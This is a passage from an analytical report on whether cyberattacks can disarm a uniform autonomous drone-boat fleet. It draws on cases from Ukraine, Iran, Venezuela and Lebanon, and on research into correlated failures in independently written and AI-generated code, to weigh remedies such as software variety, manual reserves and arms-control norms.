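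Russian hackers also attacked many other Ukrainian networks in the first week. Microsoft found that data-destroying attacks hit 22 organisations that week, about three a week over the next five weeks, and one a week by mid-April. Bateman argues that Russia apparently could not sustain the early pace for more than a few weeks. A cyberattack in April meant to cut off power to as many as 2 million people failed, whereas missiles and other physical attacks had left 4.5 million without power by early November. Bateman concludes that cyberattacks can be useful in an opening surprise but tend to matter less as a large war goes on.

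### Air defences that failed during raids

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that Israel and the United States identified as a nuclear reactor. Syria's air defences did not stop them. Press reports soon claimed that Israel had blinded the defences with a computer attack, and the raid has become a standard example of cyberwar.

The evidence that software disabled Syria's air defences during Israel's 2007 raid is thin. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and some described ordinary jamming or the bombing of a radar, either of which could explain much of the result. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 without confirming a computer attack. Lindsay says only, in a single sentence, that Israel "reportedly" used cyber operations. Nobody has established publicly how many radars or launchers failed, or whether software caused the failure. Any effect probably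 needed to last only as long as the raid. Syria did not retaliate, so the raid did not open a war.

The evidence is better for the American bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* cites several US officials who said that a cyberattack had helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft. The attackers targeted a device elsewhere on a connected military network rather than systems at the fortified sites. One official said of such operations, "You need to find the Achilles heel." One weak point apparently affected the defence of several places, which resembles the danger of a shared hub.

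The officials did not say how many launchers the attack affected or for how long. The bombers hit all three sites in less than half an hour, so a brief effect may have been enough. The war was already under way, and Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for nine days, so it is hard to tell how much the cyberattack added.

In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials said cyber operations had cut power to the capital and disrupted air defence radar and handheld radios as helicopters approached. They have released few other details. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that Venezuela's energy infrastructure was already decaying and its cyber capabilities were underdeveloped, so the operation does not show how well the same methods would work against a strong opponent.

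### The first hours of the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, said in a briefing two days later that the US cyber and space commands were the "first movers" and had degraded Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). More than 100 aircraft followed. Matishak calls Caine's remarks the most public acknowledgement yet of Cyber Command's part in a major operation (*Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*).

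*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Israeli intelligence also had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. The cameras helped confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be at a meeting that morning. Another operation disrupted mobile phones near his compound so that his guards could not receive a warning, and an air strike killed him. The attackers needed to disable only a few phone masts because the weapon they were protecting was already on its way to one building.

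About four hours into the attack, Iran shut down its own internet. Uren doubts that this was only a response to hacking, since the government also does this during protests. But he suggests that a successful cyber campaign may limit itself by giving the victim a reason to disconnect. A drone owner that disconnected would lose contact with its own boats. Caine said the cyber effects continued through the first 57 hours, while Uren thinks the advantage lasted only a few hours. Both may be right if the later effects were much weaker.

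Caine said the operations had left Iran unable to respond effectively, but he also said American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles by the time of the briefing. Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reported that Iran had struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five countries. The head of US Space Command later confirmed that Iran had hit key radars (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*). Iran's missile crews could evidently still fight without much of their network.

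The opening attack did not settle the war either. Nakhoul (2026) reported in *As US claims victory, Iran emerges bruised but with leverage over Hormuz* that the April ceasefire left Iran's entrenched government in control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

### The pagers and the fear of discovery

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded at almost the same moment, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah received them. Because this was physical sabotage, it is weak evidence about software flaws, but it shows what can happen when an organisation buys a large batch of identical equipment from a compromised supplier.

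Reuters reported that Hezbollah had ordered about 5,000 of the pagers, and a Hezbollah source told the agency that the injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action. Hezbollah had adopted pagers partly because it feared that Israel could track its mobile phones, but the pagers gave its members another shared weakness.

American and Israeli officials told Axios that Israel had meant to save the pagers for the opening of an all-out war but acted early because Hezbollah seemed close to finding out. One American official called it a "use it or lose it" moment. The pagers, like the rival's exploit before Friday's update, were an advantage that Israel apparently expected to lose if it waited. The officials were unnamed and may have wanted to explain the timing to a surprised ally.

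The explosions came after Israel and Hezbollah had been exchanging fire for almost a year, and just before the conflict became much larger. Israel killed senior commanders on 20 September, launched a huge bombing campaign on the 23rd, killed Hezbollah's leader on the 27th and sent in ground troops a few days later. By late November Hezbollah had accepted a ceasefire on poor terms.

The pager attack is probably the strongest case here for a decisive first blow, although nobody can separate its effect from that of the bombing. Injured fighters could not return to duty as easily as a stopped boat, which could resume work after a restart. Hezbollah also could not replace the injured people quickly, whereas an owner with working factories could in principle build more boats.

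### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based missiles. The Air Force found no sign of an attack and traced the problem to a hardware fault in one underground launch centre.

Each of the five launch centres in the squadron could communicate with all 50 missiles, so that the others could take over if an enemy destroyed one. This meant that a faulty centre could also affect every missile. According to press accounts, one centre began sending messages out of turn, and errors appeared at more and more missiles. The crews then took all five centres offline, which stopped the errors but cut off contact with all 50 missiles. They restored contact by bringing the healthy centres back one at a time.

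The missiles still worked, and the Air Force said it could have launched them from an aircraft, but for a while the crews on the ground could not monitor them or rule out interference. The United States was at peace and had hundreds of other missiles, so its leaders could wait for an explanation. The owner of the boats might see something very similar on its screens during a crisis, with a hostile fleet nearby and no second force to rely on.

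### Why many researchers doubt that cyberattacks matter much in war

The best-known statistical test, *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017), used data from the earlier war in eastern Ukraine. It covered 1,841 cyberattacks between August 2013 and February 2016, along with 26,289 violent events in the Donbas region, and tested whether a rise in one side's cyberattacks helped predict a change in the other side's fighting over the following days.

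Physical attacks clearly provoked more physical attacks. When rebel violence rose, government violence rose too and peaked about two days later. Cyberattacks had no measurable effect on the timing of the fighting. After 30 days, changes in government operations accounted for 12 percent of the variation in rebel violence, while no kind of cyberattack accounted for more than 2 percent. The two sides' hackers did not seem to respond to each other.

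Kostyuk and Zhukov interviewed experts who offered five possible reasons: too few resources, poor coordination, a shortage of targets, no audience and little effort. Ukraine's security service once set up a cyber department but closed it after a year.

The study is good evidence that harassment by hackers does not change a war from day to day. It is much weaker evidence about a disarming strike, because most of the attacks were low-level, such as flooding websites with traffic, and the data contain nothing like a single attack that stops an army's weapons. Kostyuk and Zhukov also left out several long-running spying campaigns because their intensity did not vary over time.

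According to a notice from the Saltzman Institute at Columbia University, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue in their 2019 article *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that cyber conflicts have not escalated because cyber tools are badly suited to escalation. They give four reasons. A state may have no suitable cyber weapon ready when it wants to retaliate. If it does have one, the effects are uncertain and often small. Using the weapon may mean losing it or a source of intelligence. And because cyberattacks usually do limited damage, victims rarely think they are worth answering with bombs.

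These reasons are convincing when a quarrel begins with hacking and might get worse, but less so when a government has already decided on war and has spent years preparing access to its opponent's systems. Russia in 2022 and the United States in 2026 used cyberattacks to support invasions or bombing they had already planned. The argument about the strait concerns cyberattacks of this kind.

Uniform drones would also weaken some of the four reasons. The rival already has an exploit that would affect 2,000 weapons. An owner that lost its whole coastal defence would hardly consider the damage limited. The rival would still lose the exploit after one use, but it might accept that if it expected to win the war with it.

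Schneider finds support for the sceptics in large collections of cyber incidents, studies of conventional wars, wargames and surveys, none of which link cyber operations to more violent crises. But most recorded operations took place when neither side expected a major war. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in fairly calm times by giving leaders a non-lethal way to act, but can make an acute crisis worse. Gartzke and Lindsay make a similar argument about attacks on nuclear command. If Healey and Jervis are right, harmless incidents in peacetime are a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis between two fleets at sea.

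### Does the record apply to automated forces?

The record could understate the danger because the armed forces in these cases were less exposed than a drone fleet would be. Bateman found no publicly known case of Russian hackers directly disrupting Ukrainian military equipment in the field during the first ten months of the war. Ukraine entered the war with mostly Soviet-era equipment, much of which presumably had little or no connection to a network. Boats that receive orders and updates over a data link are easier for hackers to reach. However, Ukraine later received many modern foreign weapons, and Bateman found almost no credible claims that hackers had disrupted those either.

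Uniform systems would also ease the shortage of capacity that Bateman sees in Russia's campaign. By late June 2022, Microsoft had detected destructive software at 48 Ukrainian agencies and businesses, most of which presumably had their own networks and had to be attacked separately. The modem attack reached tens of thousands of devices in one morning. The numbers are not directly comparable, because a modem is much less important than a ministry, but the difference may help explain why an attacker with few skilled hackers would prefer identical targets.

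The defenders in these cases could also fall back on people and other equipment. Ukrainian units used landlines and their officers' judgement, and new Starlink terminals began to arrive four days after the Viasat attack. Iranian crews fired missiles after losing their supreme leader. A force that acts with little human input has fewer substitutes, and a new radio link will not help if the force's control program has stopped.

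The strike's success would depend heavily on how long the machines stay idle. Suppose, as before, that the rival's fleet can destroy 50 idle boats an hour. If the owner gets the boats working again in four hours, roughly as long as Uren thinks the cyber advantage over Iran lasted, the rival will have destroyed 200 of the 2,000. If the boats take two weeks to repair, as some of the modems did, the rival can destroy them all. The cases are therefore consistent with either a failed or a successful strike, depending on how each boat recovers.

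The record may also overstate what software can do, because governments advertise their successes and hide operations that failed. Most of what is public about Iran and Venezuela comes from American officials, who have an interest in impressing future opponents. But Bateman notes that a victim such as Viasat may want to play down the damage. The United States was also far stronger than Iran or Venezuela and controlled the air soon after it attacked. Erica Lonergan, who published the 2019 article as Erica Borghard, told The Record that she "would not generalize" from those two cases to a conflict with an adversary like China. The two navies in the strait may be much more evenly matched, which would give the rival less time to exploit a brief failure and more to lose if it acted too late.

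A software flaw does not seem to have caused the decision to fight in any of these cases. Russia had massed troops around Ukraine for months. The United States had spent 30 days moving forces towards Iran, and the attackers chose the hour because of Khamenei's meeting. In the pager attack, the fear of discovery changed the date, but the conflict was already under way. A rival that already meant to cross the strait and used the exploit to make the crossing easier would fit this pattern, but there is no known case of a state that was content with peace going to war because its engineers had found a flaw.

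## What would weaken the incentive to strike first?

A remedy can make the rival less sure that its exploit will disarm the owner, or make the owner less afraid to wait. Some remedies help with one but worsen the other. Most of the advice comes from specialists in nuclear command or software reliability, so the claim that it applies to a fleet of drone boats is an inference.

### How different are separately written programs?

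Splitting the boats between several control programs protects them only to the extent that the programs have different flaws. Engineers once relied on a similar assumption in N-version programming, where separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million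 random inputs and compared the answers with those of a version they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

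About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from the two universities shared failures, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

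Knight and Leveson tested one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and did not conclude that the method never works. Some of the method's advocates still objected, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing the work.

AI has made it much easier to write several versions of a program, but the versions still don't fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents running models from several companies, and kept the 48 programs that passed the same kind of entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Programs by different agents, or in different programming languages, often failed on the same inputs, and many contained the same geometrical mistake.

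Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one.

An owner that used one AI model to write all its control programs would get even less variety. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote the whole group. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language.

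The AI models that interpret images from the boats could have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Image-recognition models may behave differently, but an owner that buys from two suppliers should at least test whether both models fail on the same scenes.

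These experiments measure accidental failures, but the rival would search for harmful inputs on purpose, so the failure counts may understate how useful a shared mistake would be to it. But an exploit often depends on details of how a program uses memory, so one that works on the first program may need many changes to work on the second.

Variety can change the rival's decision even if the programs are not fully independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner's three programs share a flaw, so that a single exploit with an 80 percent chance of working would stop them all. Otherwise the rival needs three separate exploits, each with the same chance of working. The rival would then stop every boat about 66 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent if the programs were fully independent. That is below the 75 percent at which an attack became worthwhile in the earlier example.

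### What variety costs

Each extra program also gives an intruder another way into part of the fleet. The table assumes that the programs have unrelated flaws and that each exploit has an 80 percent chance of working.

| Control programs in the fleet | Chance that the rival gets into all of them | Chance that it gets into at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 99% |
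| 5 | 33% | Over 99.9% |

The middle column matters most if the rival wants to cross the strait and any one group of boats could stop it. But if the danger is that armed machines will attack people, the last column matters more, because a single group of 667 boats could do terrible damage in a crowded harbour. With three programs, an intruder is almost certain to be able to take over at least one group. The increase in risk is proportionally larger when exploits are unreliable. If each has only a 10 percent chance of working, going from one program to three raises the chance of at least one intrusion from 10 to 27 percent. An owner whose machines patrol city streets might therefore prefer a single program that it has checked very carefully.

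Running several programs on each boat involves a similar trade-off. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose wing-flap controls ran two programs and disconnected if the programs disagreed, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red in the same situation. Stopping is safe for a train, but it is what the rival wants the boats to do. If each boat ran three programs and fired only when all three agreed, the rival would need three exploits to make a boat fire on its own side but only one to keep it from firing.

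The owner would also have to maintain all this code. Knight and Leveson doubted that many projects could afford to duplicate a whole system and expected them to duplicate only the most critical functions. The owner might vary just the software that reads incoming messages and releases weapons.

### Spare hubs, stronger hubs and people

Schneider describes two options for states worried about a deliberate first strike. The safest and most expensive is to build several overlapping nodes for sensing and command. The cheaper option is to protect the nodes they already have, but this relies on defenders keeping attackers out, which Schneider notes will be difficult to prove.

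In the strait, a second command hub with different software would cut the attacker's chance of disabling the command system from 80 percent to 64 percent. An exact copy of the first hub would add very little protection against an exploit. Better protection for a single hub could achieve about the same as a second, different hub if it cut the exploit's chance of working to 64 percent. But a frightened government that cannot see how many flaws remain in its only hub may be less reassured by better protection than by a second hub it can see, even if both options are equally safe.

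Schneider also recommends preparing for manual operation, so that a damaged network loses its abilities gradually. The owner could put hand-operated sights on its gun posts, train crews to board and restart the boats, and keep some crewed patrol ships. Suppose these measures have a 40 percent chance of stopping the crossing once an exploit has stopped the boats. An exploit that stops all the boats 80 percent of the time would then open the strait 48 percent of the time. In this example, a fairly weak reserve protects the owner slightly better than splitting the fleet between three programs.

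Quick recovery makes an attack less useful, but it also gives an attacker that goes ahead anyway a reason to do lasting damage quickly, as one team in the wargame planned to. Schneider expects the effects of cyberattacks on an intelligence centre's power or cooling to wear off soon, because such places should have backups, so an attacker would have only a short time to exploit the disruption.

The reserve must not depend on the software, links or AI models that the boats use, and its crews need regular practice. This may be hard to sustain, because saving labour was one of the reasons for buying the boats.

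A state also needs some means of retaliating if its defences fail. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a 2017 proposal by the Defense Science Board for a "thin line" of nuclear and non-nuclear strike systems that could survive cyberattacks. The study recommends keeping some non-digital equipment, reducing complexity and using more than one supplier. For the owner in the strait, the equivalent might be a few missile batteries with their own software that can reach the rival's ports. The rival would then have to expect retaliation even if every boat stopped.

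Forces that are sure to survive also give leaders time to think. The study group behind the report debated whether a president warned of a nuclear attack should be able to order a response that would go out only after a delay, such as ten hours, and cancel it if the warning proved false. Unlike predelegation, this would not let more people start a war. Opponents feared that it would make ordering a nuclear attack too easy, that the cancellation might not work, and that news of the order could provoke the other side. An owner with a dependable reserve could avoid these problems by waiting before giving any order.

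### Keeping nuclear weapons on separate systems

Giving the nuclear missiles their own sensors, links and software would reassure an owner whose boats had failed, even if the rival didn't know the systems were separate. The Arms Control Association proposes such separation as one way to prevent unintended escalation.

Separation can also make a deliberate attack more attractive, as Schneider's comparison of network types suggested, especially if the nuclear network has only a few hubs. The rival in the strait might also be more willing to attack the boats, because it would no longer risk disabling the missiles by mistake. The owner would accept a somewhat higher risk of conventional attack in return for a lower risk of nuclear war, which seems a good trade if the nuclear network has enough nodes and paths of its own.

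### Can states agree not to attack?

Repairs by one side may not be enough. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that such repairs could even make a crisis less stable if one state becomes much more confident in its systems than its opponent is in its own. If both navies in the strait had flawed drone fleets and only the owner repaired its own, the rival would become the frightened side.

One proposal is a norm against cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems, including their command networks. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think it could help even if someone broke it, because the victim might be more likely to suspect criminals or terrorists than another government. Nuclear-armed states do not appear to have jointly adopted such a norm. The United States and Russia agreed in September 2021 to set up a working group that could have discussed the risks of new weapons technologies. President Biden suspended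 the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and a year later, according to the Arms Control Association, the two sides had no plans to resume them.

A pledge about nuclear command would protect the boats only if they shared systems with the missiles. In that case, the owner would have to disclose which systems they shared, despite the risk described earlier.

More governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to do so in November 2024, and Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that Britain and France have made similar statements. These are political commitments, not treaties. They could keep a government that fears attack from handing a nuclear launch to a machine, but they don't reduce a rival's temptation to attack. Horowitz also expects states that doubt their ability to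 retaliate to be less willing to make such commitments, and those states are the most likely to want automatic launch.

Agreements on other autonomous weapons are broader but weaker. Sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding American initiative from 2023. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports wide support for UN action in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In November 2026, UN talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's article of the same title adds that opposition from the United States, Russia and others weakened the agreement, which left open whether any rules would be legally binding.

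Horowitz also suggests an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement used notifications and shared information to prevent misunderstandings between ships, and Horowitz says it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under a similar agreement, which is still only a proposal, the two navies in the strait could tell each other when a boat had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks it would work best in peacetime. An observer cannot see how autonomous a boat is, and a navy whose software has malfunctioned will have trouble proving that it was an accident.

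Restraint in cyberspace is especially hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but an exploit is a file that a state can copy and hide. A pledge might still allow spying, which is hard to distinguish from preparing an attack. Inspections thorough enough to verify restraint would probably expose the flaws that the owner wants to hide.

Unverifiable promises can still have some effect, because a state that breaks them may lose allies or trade. If breaking a pledge lowered the rival's payoff by 3 whether its attack succeeded or failed, the confidence of success it needed before attacking would rise from 75 to about 83 percent, and an exploit with an 80 percent chance of working would no longer justify an attack. But if the rival already expected a bad war, as in the example where it needed only 25 percent confidence, the pledge would make little difference.

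### What to hide and what to show

Hiding a flaw helps only until the rival finds it. After that, secrecy mainly keeps the owner's commanders and allies from preparing for a failure. Uncertainty may discourage attackers, but Schneider notes that it can also make owners complacent or anxious.

An anxious owner is also easier to bluff. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a false but believable claim to have planted malicious code could escalate a crisis as much as the code itself. The owner in the strait would fear such a claim less if its crews had recently defended the strait in an exercise with the data link switched off.

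Such an exercise would show the rival that stopping the boats might not be enough, without revealing how to stop them. It would also be more convincing than a statement that the software was secure, which any government could make. But the rival could study the reserve and plan to destroy it. Horowitz raises a related worry that sharing information on military AI might help an opponent make its own systems more reliable and therefore more effective.

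Openness about reserves works only for an owner that has one. If navies with good reserves regularly show them, rivals will start to suspect the navies that don't. An owner with a fragile force still has little to gain from revealing its condition, so it should probably keep quiet and make repairs quickly. Over time, the best policy seems to be to keep unrepaired flaws secret and openly show any defences that would work without the boats.

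Hiding the timing of updates can also help. In the earlier example, Friday's update led the rival to strike on Thursday, for an average gain of 2, rather than wait for an even chance of a compromise worth 3. If the owner instead sends updates at irregular times, and the rival sees only a 30 percent chance that one will close the flaw before next week, waiting is worth 2.2 and becomes the better choice. But if the rival sees no prospect of a compromise, it still does better to strike at once, even when the schedule is uncertain.
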